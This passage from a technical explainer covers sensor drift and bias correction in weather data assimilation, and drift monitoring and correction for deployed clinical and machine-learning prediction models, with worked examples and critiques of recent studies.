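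| Perfect | 0.33 | 0.33 K | 1.00 K | 0 | 0 |

Without an anchor, the system eventually subtracts the full 1 K in both cases. When the model is at fault, this makes accurate satellite data agree with a model that is too cold. The analysis is then 1 K too cold, but the average innovation is zero, so the innovations don't reveal the error. The correction grows gradually, passing 0.9 K after about 60 cycles, or a month at two cycles a day, so an engineer could easily mistake it for the effect of an ageing satellite.

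An anchor as noisy as the satellite cuts the mistaken correction to 0.09 K, while the justified correction still reaches 1 K. The anchor doesn't need to be very precise, because the system uses it in every cycle.

This has happened at ECMWF. Its model has temperature biases high in the stratosphere that vary with the season, and Bormann and colleagues show that these biases cause satellite corrections there to drift unrealistically. According to a 2020 ECMWF technical note, VarBC essentially makes the satellite data unbiased relative to the model's background, which leaves it vulnerable to errors in that background.

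ECMWF therefore monitors the corrections themselves. An automatic system checks them daily against fixed limits and variable limits learned from data, and a person investigates any alarm. Like the fixed reference in the previous section, the fixed limits do not move with the correction.

VarBC works best when other observations constrain the analysis. After a cosmic storm abruptly changed the bias of one channel on the NOAA-9 satellite, quality control at first rejected most of that channel's data. The system then adjusted the correction over successive cycles and gradually accepted the data again, without abruptly disturbing the analysis.

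### Radio occultation and other anchors

Weather balloons were the traditional anchor. Their instruments, called radiosondes, give detailed profiles of the air, but the balloons are launched mostly from populated areas. Radio occultation has much better global coverage. In this technique, a satellite receives signals from navigation satellites after they pass through the edge of the atmosphere, which bends them by an amount that depends on the temperature and humidity along the path.

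Cucurull, Anthes and Tsao (2014), in *Radio occultation observations as anchor observations in numerical weather prediction models*, tested the value of radio occultation in the forecasting system of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. Over three months, adding radio occultation data made the corrections to infrared and microwave satellite observations smaller and more accurate, and more satellite observations passed quality control. The corrections could shrink because some of what the system had been correcting as satellite error was actually model error.

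ECMWF's records of past weather cover a much longer period. Bormann and colleagues report that radio occultation data, which became plentiful in 2006, have provided a good anchor for stratospheric temperatures since the middle of that year. Before then, model bias affected the satellite corrections where other anchors were scarce. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because other parts of the observing system also changed, but it fits the shorter trial. A shift in the satellite corrections around 2006 could therefore have occurred without any change in the satellites.

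Anchors can be biased too. Sunlight warms the temperature sensors on radiosondes, so they read high in the daytime, and changing the equipment changes the bias. Fowler and colleagues note that radio occultation also has small biases, and that an anchor's bias does more damage when the system gives the anchor more weight.

An anchor also has to be in the right place. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) shows that anchors work best when they measure the same variables as the satellite. Anchors that measure other variables help only if the errors in the two sets of variables are strongly correlated and the model has a similar bias in both. Otherwise, they may not correct the model error that affects the satellite.

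Around 2 hPa, roughly 40 km up, neither radiosondes nor radio occultation constrain the model well enough. ECMWF therefore used one satellite channel, AMSU-A channel 14, without any correction. It assumed that the channel had some bias, but less than the model.

This kept the corrections for other stratospheric channels from drifting, but it left real differences between satellites uncorrected. ECMWF's *Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation* (2016) replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a term in the cost function that penalises large corrections. The scheme controlled the drift, corrected differences between satellites and between viewing angles, and made the analysis agree better with other observations. For ozone, it removed the need to assume that one channel on each instrument was unbiased. ECMWF now uses the scheme in daily forecasting for channel 14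 and for a similar channel on a newer instrument.

The constraint reflects a judgement about which source is more reliable and adds no evidence about the atmosphere. In the scalar example without an anchor, adding a penalty of β²/10 to the cost function reduces the eventual correction from 1 K to 0.48 K, whether the model is cold or the satellite reads 1 K high. This is an improvement if the model is cold, but it leaves more than half the error if the satellite reads high. The constraint therefore makes sense in the upper stratosphere, where the model is known to be less reliable than the satellite, but would be harder to justify for an instrument known to drift.

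### When the anchor observation arrives

ECMWF assimilates observations in 12-hour windows. If the model is biased, its error grows through the window, so an anchor near the end contains more information about that error. Fowler and colleagues studied this with a ten-step window in which the model added a bias of 0.01 at each step. The previous forecast had left the starting state 0.112 too high.

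The table gives the error in the satellite correction according to their formula, for an anchor with a variance of 1.

| Satellite observation | Anchor observation | Error in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | End | 0.010 |
| End | End | 0.023 |
| End | Halfway | 0.032 |

When the anchor is halfway through and the satellite observation is at the end, the model accumulates five more steps of bias after the anchor. The anchor doesn't measure this bias, and part of it ends up in the satellite correction, where a more precise anchor can't remove it. When the anchor comes last, the extra model error it measures has the opposite effect and partly cancels the rest.

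A late anchor makes the state estimate at the start of the window less accurate. Because the model in this example runs too warm, the system can match a precise anchor at the end only by starting too cold. A perfect anchor at the end makes the final estimate exact but leaves the starting estimate 0.088 too low. With a perfect anchor halfway through the window, the starting estimate is 0.046 too low and the final estimate is 0.053 too high.

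Over repeated cycles, errors in the correction and errors in the state affect each other. Fowler and colleagues simulated this with the Lorenz 96 model, 40 linked equations that imitate some of the atmosphere's chaotic behaviour. They gave the assimilation system a large model error and the satellite an offset of 0.5, then ran the ten-cycle simulation 500 times.

When the anchors were noisier than the satellite and came before it, the average correction had the wrong sign by the third cycle. This arrangement also gave the most biased state estimate of the three, because the bad correction had corrupted the satellite data. Placing the anchors late is therefore safer when they are noisier than the satellite. When they were more precise, there was a trade-off, because placing them last still gave the best satellite correction but placing them halfway gave the least biased state.

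These experiments are idealised, and both kinds of observation measured every variable directly. Fowler and colleagues say that late anchors also worked better for the satellite correction in tests with more realistic, partial observations. For reconstructions of weather before 2006, they suggest choosing windows so that the few available anchors fall near the end of each one.

The simulations also raise doubts about a common measure of an observation type's value, which is how much it reduced the error of the next forecast. Halving the number of anchors always harmed forecasts more than halving the number of satellite observations, yet satellite observations sometimes scored higher on this measure. It leaves out the benefit that builds up over many cycles as anchors keep the satellite corrections accurate. A weather service that relied on it could cut the observations that its satellite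 data depend on.

### Instrument bias in learned weather models

Most learned weather models rely on conventional data assimilation systems to correct for instrument drift. They train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by data assimilation, and start each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of current weather made the same way. The assimilation system has already corrected the satellite data, so drift affects these models only through the errors that remain.

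Machine-learning weather models may have trouble with a changing climate. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) cites earlier work in which predicted winter temperatures over land resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years before. In its own comparison, errors did not grow consistently after the training years, which ended in 2016 for one model and 2017 for another. They rose and fell in much the same years as the errors of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, so some years were probably just harder to predict.

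*GraphDOP* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) describes an ECMWF model that works without the conventional system. The model learns only from observations, most of them uncombined readings from individual instruments. It takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts the instruments' readings for the next 12. ECMWF trained it on data from 2004 to 2021.

Alexe and colleagues acknowledge that observations contain systematic errors that may change over time. To study this further, they built versions of the satellite data with and without VarBC corrections. VarBC used a physical model to estimate the corrections, so the corrected version is not fully independent of such a model.

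GraphDOP can learn a constant bias during training without anyone estimating it, because if a satellite always reads 0.5 K high, the best prediction of its next reading is also 0.5 K high. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) as support for the idea that GraphDOP represents the characteristics of different observing systems.

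Drift that begins after training is harder to tell from real change. GraphDOP's parameters are fixed by then, and its published design has no bias parameters that update each cycle. A new sensor offset could therefore alter its internal state as a real change in the atmosphere would, unless readings from other instruments outweighed it. Because GraphDOP uses no background forecast, errors can't build up from one analysis to the next as they do in a system that starts from its own previous estimate. However, a drifted satellite would still bias every new window.

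These expectations come from the design, and the published forecast scores do not test them. Boucher and colleagues report that GraphDOP now matches ECMWF's physics-based model for upper-air variables at 12 hours and starts with a smaller error for temperature near the ground (1.8 K against 2.4 K). But the scores are for June 2022, only months after the 2024 version's training data ended, so the instruments had little time to age.

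ECMWF is also preparing radio occultation data for GraphDOP, and early experiments suggest the data are particularly valuable. But they would not automatically work as an anchor. Engineers set VarBC to treat them as unbiased, whereas GraphDOP would have to learn from past data how much to rely on them.

Engineers could at least calculate which drifts would matter most. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) computes how sensitive GraphDOP's weather forecasts are to each input. In one example, it traces the predicted temperature on the island of Kerguelen to satellite readings mainly from west of the island, where its weather comes from. Multiplying such sensitivities by an assumed sensor error, as in the Jacobian formula for a frozen model, would estimate how far a drifting channel moves the forecast.

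The same question applies to other learned systems. *HealDA* (2026) estimates the state of the atmosphere with a network that takes in satellite observations without bias correction, so the network has to account for each instrument's errors. ECMWF's AIFS-DOP, cited in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), is another model that forecasts from observations alone.

A learned observation operator can hide a bias in a different way. In *Deep-Learned Observation Operators for Artificial Intelligence Weather Forecasting Models*, Lieberman, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) trained networks to calculate, from a model's atmospheric state, the readings a microwave satellite instrument would give. One learned to reproduce a physics-based operator, and another to predict the satellite's actual readings. A third received those readings as an extra input and predicted the innovation directly.

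The table shows the typical error in the innovations, compared with those from the physics-based operator.

| What the network learned to predict | All scenes | Clear sky over ocean |
|---|---|---|
| The physics-based operator's output | 1.21 K | 0.92 K |
| The satellite's actual readings | 2.28 K | 1.24 K |
| The innovation | 0.95 K | 0.69 K |

The second network predicted the satellite's readings best but produced the worst innovations. It had learned the usual difference between the model state and the observations, including biases in the model state, and removed it. This made the innovations smaller, so an assimilation system would have had less evidence for correcting the model. VarBC without an anchor fails in the same way, except that here the failure happens during training.

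The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second network because it treats the physics-based operator as correct even over the Sahara and summer polar ice, where the operator has known errors that the network removed. Lieberman and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the target according to the source of the error. If the model state is wrong, the error should show up in the innovation. If the operator lacks some physics, such as how microwaves penetrate sand, it may be better to learn the actual readings. That choice requires knowing the cause beforehand. The training and main test data also both come from 2022, so the results provide little evidence about ageing instruments.

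A system can be tested over time, as *Machine-Learning Emulation of Satellite Greenhouse Gas Retrievals* (2026) shows for a simpler task. It trained four kinds of model to estimate greenhouse gases from GOSAT satellite readings, then tested them on later observations. Accuracy generally fell as the gap between the training and test periods grew. The decline alone is not enough to identify the cause, because carbon dioxide rises every year while the instrument ages.

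To separate sensor drift from real change in GraphDOP, researchers could add a slowly growing offset to one satellite channel in past data and leave everything else unchanged. They could then compare GraphDOP's forecasts with those of a system that uses VarBC, with and without radio occultation data. No such test of GraphDOP appears to have been published.

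## In deployed systems, does an alarm on the inputs mean that the model is wrong?

An alarm on the inputs means that the inputs have probably changed. It doesn't mean that the model is wrong, because many changes leave its predictions as good as before. A model can also become wrong while the distribution of its inputs stays the same, and an input monitor can't detect that.

All four combinations can occur in the thermometer example. Engineers fitted the fever model when the thermometer was accurate and patients averaged 37.2 °C, and have not updated the model since.

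| What happens | Mean reading | Mean predicted chance of fever | Patients with fever | Inputs shifted? | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 37.2 | 13% | 13% | No | No |
| Patients 0.5 cooler | 36.7 | 3.6% | 3.2% | Yes | Hardly |
| Thermometer reads 0.5 low | 36.7 | 3.6% | 13% | Yes | Yes |
| Patients 0.5 warmer, thermometer reads 0.5 low | 37.2 | 13% | 33% | No | Yes |

In the last row, influenza raises patients' temperatures while the thermometer drifts down, and the two changes cancel out in the readings. A third of the patients have a fever, but the model predicts that about an eighth do. At a reading of 37.6 °C, the chance of fever is 64 per cent, but the model still gives 1.3 per cent. Comparing the readings with a fixed reference would show no difference, however many readings were collected. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation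 is enough to delay an alarm.

A model can get worse while its inputs stay the same, even when no sensor is faulty. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated a change in how the outcome depends on one input, limited to cases where that input was extreme, in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* The distribution of the inputs did not change. MMD detected the change in about 6 per cent of the simulated datasets, close to the 5 per cent expected from false alarms alone. Their own method, which uses outcomes, detected it in 56 per cent.

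### Changes that the model ignores

Drift at right angles to a model's sensitivities does not move its output, as the linear model with two drifting sensors showed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created changes of this kind inside two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 internal features, h, and its last layer computes a score for each disease as Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

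W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

and no score moves, however large δ is. Badea and colleagues added such changes, in three sizes, to the features of 2,000 images. A monitor that compared the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared the scores raised none. The feature alarms were correct, since the features had changed, but every prediction was the same as before.

A real camera fault would be unlikely to align so closely with the weights, so the team also distorted the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring, darkening or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of these tests and the score monitor in 52 per cent. For a typical distortion, about 87 per cent of the change in the features (measured by squared length) lay in directions that don't affect the last layer's output.

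The size of a feature change was also a poor guide to how much the Brier score worsened. Badea and colleagues tried to predict the damage from each kind of distortion using only the other kinds. Assuming average damage every time gave a typical error of 0.0148, and measures of change in the features did no better. Using the change in the mean predicted probability cut the error to 0.0068. For loss of AUC, however, an MMD measure on the features was the best predictor, and the change in the mean predicted probability did worse than assuming the average. A monitor that predicts one kind of harm well may therefore predict another poorly.

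The feature monitor could also miss harm. In two other networks, Badea and colleagues changed the features just enough to add a constant to every disease score, much as the biased sensor added 1 to every case's log-odds in the earlier risk example. The two larger additions worsened the Brier score in both networks. The score monitor raised an alarm in all four cases, but the feature monitor never did.

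The study tested controlled changes to stored images, not a deployment. Its two original classifiers also had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on the test images, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. The two later networks were slightly above that minimum and showed the same separation between feature alarms and score alarms.

### Hospital models followed for years

Hospitals eventually learn most outcomes, so their records can show whether a shift did any harm. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* summarises a study by Davis and colleagues, who used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build models that predict acute kidney injury, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. Over those years, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent, while patients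 became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2017 thesis that used national cohorts from the same hospitals, reports less calibration drift in random forests and neural networks than in regression models.

An input monitor would probably have detected the older patients, but their age and illnesses would have suggested more kidney injuries when there were fewer. The same article gives a starker example, EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, while actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. Its overestimate of deaths grew from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7.

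Better surgery could explain this, and so could a change in measurement, if patients' illnesses were recorded more thoroughly. Neither these figures nor those for kidney injury are enough to distinguish the two explanations.

*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of several more recent clinical AI deployments, also found that calibration got worse before the AUC did, and by more. Missing inputs, delays in the data and changes in which features were available were more closely associated with the decline than patients' demographics or the frequency of the outcome, and they often appeared first. These are only associations, but missing values and delays are easy to count, and a rise in either gives engineers a specific problem to investigate.

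*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest field example of a shift without measured harm. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 findings. Its drift detector applied MMD to compressed images combined with the classifier's outputs, comparing 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. After COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the detector raised an alarm, with some delay, but the classifier's average AUC hardly changed.

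The stable AUC doesn't show that the classifier was safe to use. It covered only the 14 findings the model was trained to detect, and an average can stay stable while performance on one finding gets worse. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospitals, the average scores changed by less than 3 per cent, but scores for individual findings changed more. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote them could also have affected the measured performance.

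The absence of an alarm did not prove that the inputs were stable either. In simulated shifts with 4,000 images in each of the two samples compared, the combined detector detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35. It detected increases in inpatients or patients over 65 only at 30 per cent, and in male patients only at 40 per cent. With 500 images per sample, it missed the increase in male patients at every size tested, up to 50 per cent. A small hospital may take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

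The study provides little evidence about ageing or replaced equipment because it included only images from the ten most common devices. Its rolling comparison is also better suited to detecting an epidemic than a slow drift.

### When the equipment changes

To isolate the effect of a change in measurement, researchers need to measure the same patients with both the old and new methods. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) used such data in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*. Their models identify malignant breast lumps partly from stiffness, which an ultrasound machine estimates from the speed of waves through the tissue. They trained the models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software, then tested them on 385 others measured with both the original and an updated version.

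The lumps were the same, but the change in the instrument raised the average speed in the first measurement from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. Almost any input monitor would have raised an alarm. Yet the AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for a regression model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for a model built from decision trees. It fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third model, which fits curves in segments.

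The two improvements are plausible, because the manufacturer had designed the update to distinguish malignant lumps better. But the AUC measures only how well the models ranked patients. The 63 per cent increase in readings could have made the predicted risks too high even in the models that ranked patients better, and the published calibration plots cannot rule this out because they cover the original software. The evidence for the third model's decline is also fairly weak (p = 0.045). Finally, a software update is an abrupt change, unlike the ageing of a sensor.

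*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a change found when Google's mammography system was deployed silently, without affecting the women's care, at 12 screening sites in London in 2023. The team had used data from about 2016 to set the system's threshold for recalling a woman for more tests. After roughly two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

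The threshold no longer matched the scores, which could have sent hundreds of extra women for tests. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new data, so it did not reveal the problem.

Newer equipment is a plausible cause. In the study's older data from 115,973 women, the system recalled 10.9 per cent of those imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on an older one. But the two machines had imaged different women, and the London deployment also differed from the older data in its sites and year. The human readers' results had shifted too. The study therefore can't show how much of the change came from the machines.

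Differences in equipment are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, published in 2026, covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme. It found that image-processing versions, settings and dose levels varied, and that software versions had changed over time. It did not measure how these differences affect an AI system's accuracy.

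### The burden of false alarms

Even when nothing has changed, a monitor raises some alarms. A test with limits of three standard errors errs on 0.27 per cent of days, or about once a year for a single feature tested daily. With 128 independent features, the probability that at least one passes its limit on a given day is

1 − 0.9973¹²⁸ ≈ 0.29

That is a false alarm on about 107 days a year. If one sensor a year develops a real fault, engineers would have to investigate around a hundred false alarms for each real one, and they would probably stop long before they had investigated that many.

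The Bonferroni correction brings false alarms back to about one a year. Another option is to act only when the same feature passes the three-standard-error limit two days in a row, which happens by chance about once in three years across 128 features. If one of those features drifts as in the ramp example, this rule raises an alarm on about day 21 on average, compared with day 23 for the Bonferroni limit. It is slightly faster and gives fewer false alarms, but only if successive days are independent. A week of unusual weather could push a working sensor's readings past the limit several days in a row.

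Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms for five detectors over 30 simulated days, drawing each day's batch at random from a standard census dataset with 14 features. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised everyone's age over ten days and counted the share of days with an alarm. One of the detectors, LSDD (least-squares density difference), directly estimates the difference between two distributions.

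| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, age up 5 years | Drift days detected, age up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

With batches of 50, PSI raised an alarm every day. This fits the earlier arithmetic: chance alone adds about 0.18 to the index at that batch size, Singh's alarm limit was 0.2, and any of 14 features could exceed it. With batches of 300 or more, PSI raised no false alarms.

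KS appears to be the best choice in this test, but its false-alarm counts are hard to accept. A rate of 0.2 days in 30, averaged over five runs, means one alarm in 150 days. Singh describes an uncorrected test at the 5 per cent level, which should give seven or eight alarms in that time on one continuous feature alone, and many more on 14. The tables also show the same counts with and without the Bonferroni correction for KS, LSDD and MMD at every batch size, although Singh attributes a substantial reduction to the correction. The two versions may have used the same threshold by mistake. The paper also gives the corrected threshold, 0.05/14, as about 0.007, when it is about 0.0036.

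MMD's failure to detect even a 20-year rise in age may also be due to the set-up. The listed preprocessing does not include putting the features on a common scale, so a feature with large values could have masked the change in age. The study used one dataset and shifted only age, by at least half a year per day. It gives good evidence that PSI needs large batches, but little evidence about which detector suits a slowly ageing sensor.

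### Monitoring performance instead

Many of these difficulties disappear if engineers compare the model's predictions with the true outcomes. Harmless shifts then cause no alarms except by chance, and engineers can see errors that occur without a change in the inputs. If true outcomes arrive quickly, for every case, and from a source independent of the drifting sensor, performance monitoring is the better basis for deciding whether the model is wrong. Input monitoring still helps to find the cause.

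Outcomes often don't meet those conditions. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, more than half of the outcomes arrived late. In total, 2,001 women turned out to have cancer. Screening found 876 of the cancers at the time, another 336 appeared before the next screening, and that screening, three years later, found the remaining 789.

The early outcomes were also selective, because a woman got a prompt diagnosis only if the original screening had raised a suspicion. The AI system's sensitivity (the share of cancers it detected) was 91.3 per cent for the cancers found at the time, but 54.1 per cent for all 2,001. Both figures are correct, but a monitoring team with only the first would know very little about the cancers that people miss.

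When outcomes are rare, performance takes a long time to measure, even if the outcomes arrive on time. The London deployment covered 9,266 women, of whom 73 had a cancer found by screening. With so few cancers, a sensitivity of 91.3 per cent has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, so it would have to fall by about 10 points to pass a three-standard-error limit. The recall rate can be measured without diagnoses. At the first service, its standard error was 0.9 points after 1,358 women, so two weeks were enough to show that something was wrong.

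A fixed sampling plan can also hide a decline. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks a model every month on 90 men and 10 women, matching the mix of its patients. The model errs on 8 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, so the check gives an error rate of 9.2 per cent. If the hospital's patients change to 90 per cent women, the true rate rises to 18.8 per cent, but the monthly check still gives 9.2 per cent. An input monitor is useful here because it shows that the sample no longer represents the patients.

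Kore and colleagues similarly point out that if drift affects the software that generates the labels, measured performance can stay high while real performance falls. This happened in the thermometer example, where the hospital recorded fevers using the drifting thermometer.

### Combining inputs and outcomes

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test for changed data and for worse performance separately, with a stated error rate for each. For performance, the hypothesis to be rejected is

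M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest decline that doctors consider acceptable. The tolerance prevents alarms about trivial declines.

In their scheme, a detected change in the data triggers the performance test, and a decline in performance leads to a search for the patients affected. This saves labels because hospitals collect outcomes where they are most needed. But a first step that checks only the inputs never triggers the second when the inputs stay the same, as in the last row of the thermometer table. Dolin and colleagues include a first-step test on inputs and outcomes together, which would cover that case but itself needs labels.

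A small random sample of outcomes, collected on a schedule whether or not there is an alarm, would fill much of this gap. In that last row, the model predicts fever in 13 per cent of patients when 33 per cent have one. Measuring about 25 patients with an independent, accurate thermometer would be enough to put the difference at three standard errors. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points to the same standard would take about 2,500 patients.

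Dolin and colleagues also suggest surrogate outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days when the outcome of interest is readmission within 90 days. They warn that surrogates add noise and may become less reliable over time. Their position paper lists choosing a test and coping with scarce labels as open problems.

Once some outcomes are available, SHIFT, the method from the 2025 study of model decay, can help to find who is affected and why. It splits the rise in a model's average loss into two parts:

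total change = (old loss rates applied to new inputs − old average loss) + (new average loss − old loss rates applied to new inputs)

The first part is the effect of receiving different inputs, and the second is the effect of a changed relation between input and outcome. In the earlier risk example, a sensor that read 0.5 too high raised the error rate from 22.2 to 26.7 per cent. If each reading had kept its old error rate, the average over the new readings would have been 20.4 per cent. The first part is therefore −1.8 points and the second +6.3 points. The changed relation causes all of the harm, and the shift in the inputs makes that harm look smaller.

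SHIFT tests whether either part has caused an unacceptable decline in any sizeable subgroup. It uses half of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the other half to test it, to avoid mistaking a chance cluster of errors for a real one. It then checks whether a change in one or a few variables is enough to explain the decline. In a simulation where one shifted variable had no effect on the model or the outcome, KS flagged the variable but SHIFT did not.

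Singh and colleagues used SHIFT to find a measurement fault in real hospital data. They took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict unplanned readmissions and applied it at a hospital that serves many disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent on average, but by 15.4 per cent in a subgroup containing 42 per cent of the new patients. SHIFT linked both kinds of change to the number of emergency visits. This suggested to the researchers that the variable's definition had changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected the extraction, the shift in inputs no longer caused a significant decline in any subgroup. However, this comparison was between two hospitals, and SHIFT needs outcomes from both sides of a comparison. If it were used to compare periods of time instead, any delay in the labels would delay its results.

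Other methods are meant to raise an alarm only when drift harms the model's performance. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas described earlier uses labels to do this. Badea and colleagues describe a method by Amoukou and others that needs no new labels. It trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors, finds a cut-off that reliably identifies high-error cases in old data, and raises an alarm when too many new cases exceed it. Badea and colleagues' simplified version performed poorly, but its error model explained less than a tenth of the variation in errors, so they do not count this as evidence against the original.

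When a sensor drifts, Amoukou's method has the same weakness as other methods that estimate accuracy without new outcomes. In the risk example, it would put the error rate at 20.4 per cent instead of 26.7. So although the method can filter out harmless shifts in the population, it could also suppress the alarm that a failing sensor should raise.

### What regulators expect

US guidance emphasises performance more than inputs. According to Dolin and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for software used as a medical device call for continuing evaluation, including prospective and statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework also treats monitoring after deployment as essential. An input-drift detector alone would not meet an expectation that performance be monitored, though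 it could help to decide when to collect new outcomes.

Practice fell well short of these expectations in 2025. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe most existing monitoring as sporadic, manual checks of average performance by clinicians.

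## Once drift is found, should the sensor, the inputs or the model be corrected?

Engineers who find drift can repair the sensor, adjust its readings in software or change the model. Each remedy depends on an assumption that they usually can't confirm from the inputs alone.

| Remedy | What engineers need | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the sensor | A trusted standard | The sensor responds to the standard as it does in normal use |
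| Correct the inputs | A model of the distortion, such as an offset | The distortion has that form, and real changes have not affected the estimate of its size |
| Reweight the old training data | Old labelled data and new inputs | The relation of outcome to input has not changed |
| Retrain the model | New labels | The labels don't depend on the drifting sensor |

Engineers correct the sensor or the inputs to give the model the readings it would have received during training, even if those readings differ from the true values. A thermometer that read 0.1 °C low throughout training should still read 0.1 °C low after the repair, unless they also refit the model.

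Some input corrections need no standard because they use only differences between readings. In the ramp example, subtracting the previous day's mean leaves 0.01σ of drift, however long the drift has lasted. *LDAC-Net* (2026), a paper on cheap gas sensors, notes that subtracting an earlier reading also discards the absolute level, which helps to identify the gas. Similarly, a patient with a steady temperature of 39 °C would show a difference of zero, which hides the fever. Subtraction also fails to correct gain errors, because a sensor with a gain of 0.9 still reports only nine-tenths of every change.

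### Reweighting the old training data

Suppose engineers have labelled data from before the change but only unlabelled inputs from after it. They want a model f with a low average loss L on the new data, which is

average new loss = ∫∫ L(f(x), y) p_new(y|x) p_new(x) dy dx

Under covariate shift, p_new(y|x) equals p_old(y|x). Making that substitution, then multiplying and dividing by p_old(x), gives

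average new loss = ∫∫ L(f(x), y) w(x) p_old(y|x) p_old(x) dy dx, with w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

This is an average over the old data, with each example's loss multiplied by the density ratio w(x). Engineers can therefore estimate the new loss, and train a model to reduce it, without new labels. They can also find w(x) without estimating the two densities separately. If a domain classifier, trained on equal numbers of old and new inputs, gives a probability c(x) that an input is new, then w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

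The method fails when a sensor gains a constant offset. In the earlier risk example, the true values have a standard normal distribution, the risk is σ(2z), and the sensor begins to read 0.5 high. The density ratio is then

w(x) = exp(0.5x − 0.125)

An old example with a reading of 1 gets a weight of 1.45, and one with a reading of −1 gets a weight of 0.54. The weighted old readings have exactly the same distribution as the drifted ones, as intended.

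But weighting only changes how much each old example counts, so the labels stay attached to the wrong readings. In the old data, a reading of 1 came from a true value of 1, where the risk is 88 per cent. After the drift, the same reading comes from a true value of 0.5, where the risk is 73 per cent. Refitting the model to the weighted old data therefore gives σ(2x) again.

The weighted data also overestimate the outcome rate, at 64.8 per cent instead of 50.0, and the model's accuracy, at 79.6 per cent instead of 73.3. These estimates would be right if the sensor were sound and the true values had risen by 0.5. Engineers should instead correct the offset by subtracting 0.5 from each new reading, or by adding 0.5 to each old reading and retraining the model with the original labels.

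Even under genuine covariate shift, reweighting doesn't improve a model that already has the right formula, and it can't provide information about inputs that never occurred in the old data. Large shifts also leave most of the weight on a few examples. If the inputs are normally distributed and their mean moves by b standard deviations, n weighted examples are roughly as informative as n·exp(−b²) unweighted ones. That is 78 per cent of the data for a shift of 0.5 and less than 2 per cent for a shift of 2.

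### Matching the new readings to the old distribution

Distribution matching assumes the opposite, that the sensor caused the entire change in the inputs. For a single sensor, engineers can replace each new reading with the reference reading at the same percentile. In the risk example, this subtracts 0.5 from every reading, which is correct if the sensor has drifted.

The correction is harder to find when there are many channels. Ali and colleagues estimate the physical parameters of the damage, such as how far a detector plane has moved or how much signal each cell has lost. They apply a correction T_θ to the changed data and look for the parameters θ that make the corrected data's distribution match that of an undamaged detector. The method doesn't need labels for the damage or pairs of matching events from before and after it.

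They compare the distributions using the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution were a heap of sand, this would be the smallest average distance that the sand would have to travel to turn one heap into the other. A second network, called the critic, estimates it by giving every event a score. The score can change by at most one unit when the event changes by one unit. Under that restriction, the largest possible gap between the average scores of the two datasets equals the distance, so the search solves

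min over θ, max over C: average C(reference) − average C(T_θ(changed))

Training alternates between adjusting the critic C to widen the gap and adjusting θ to narrow it.

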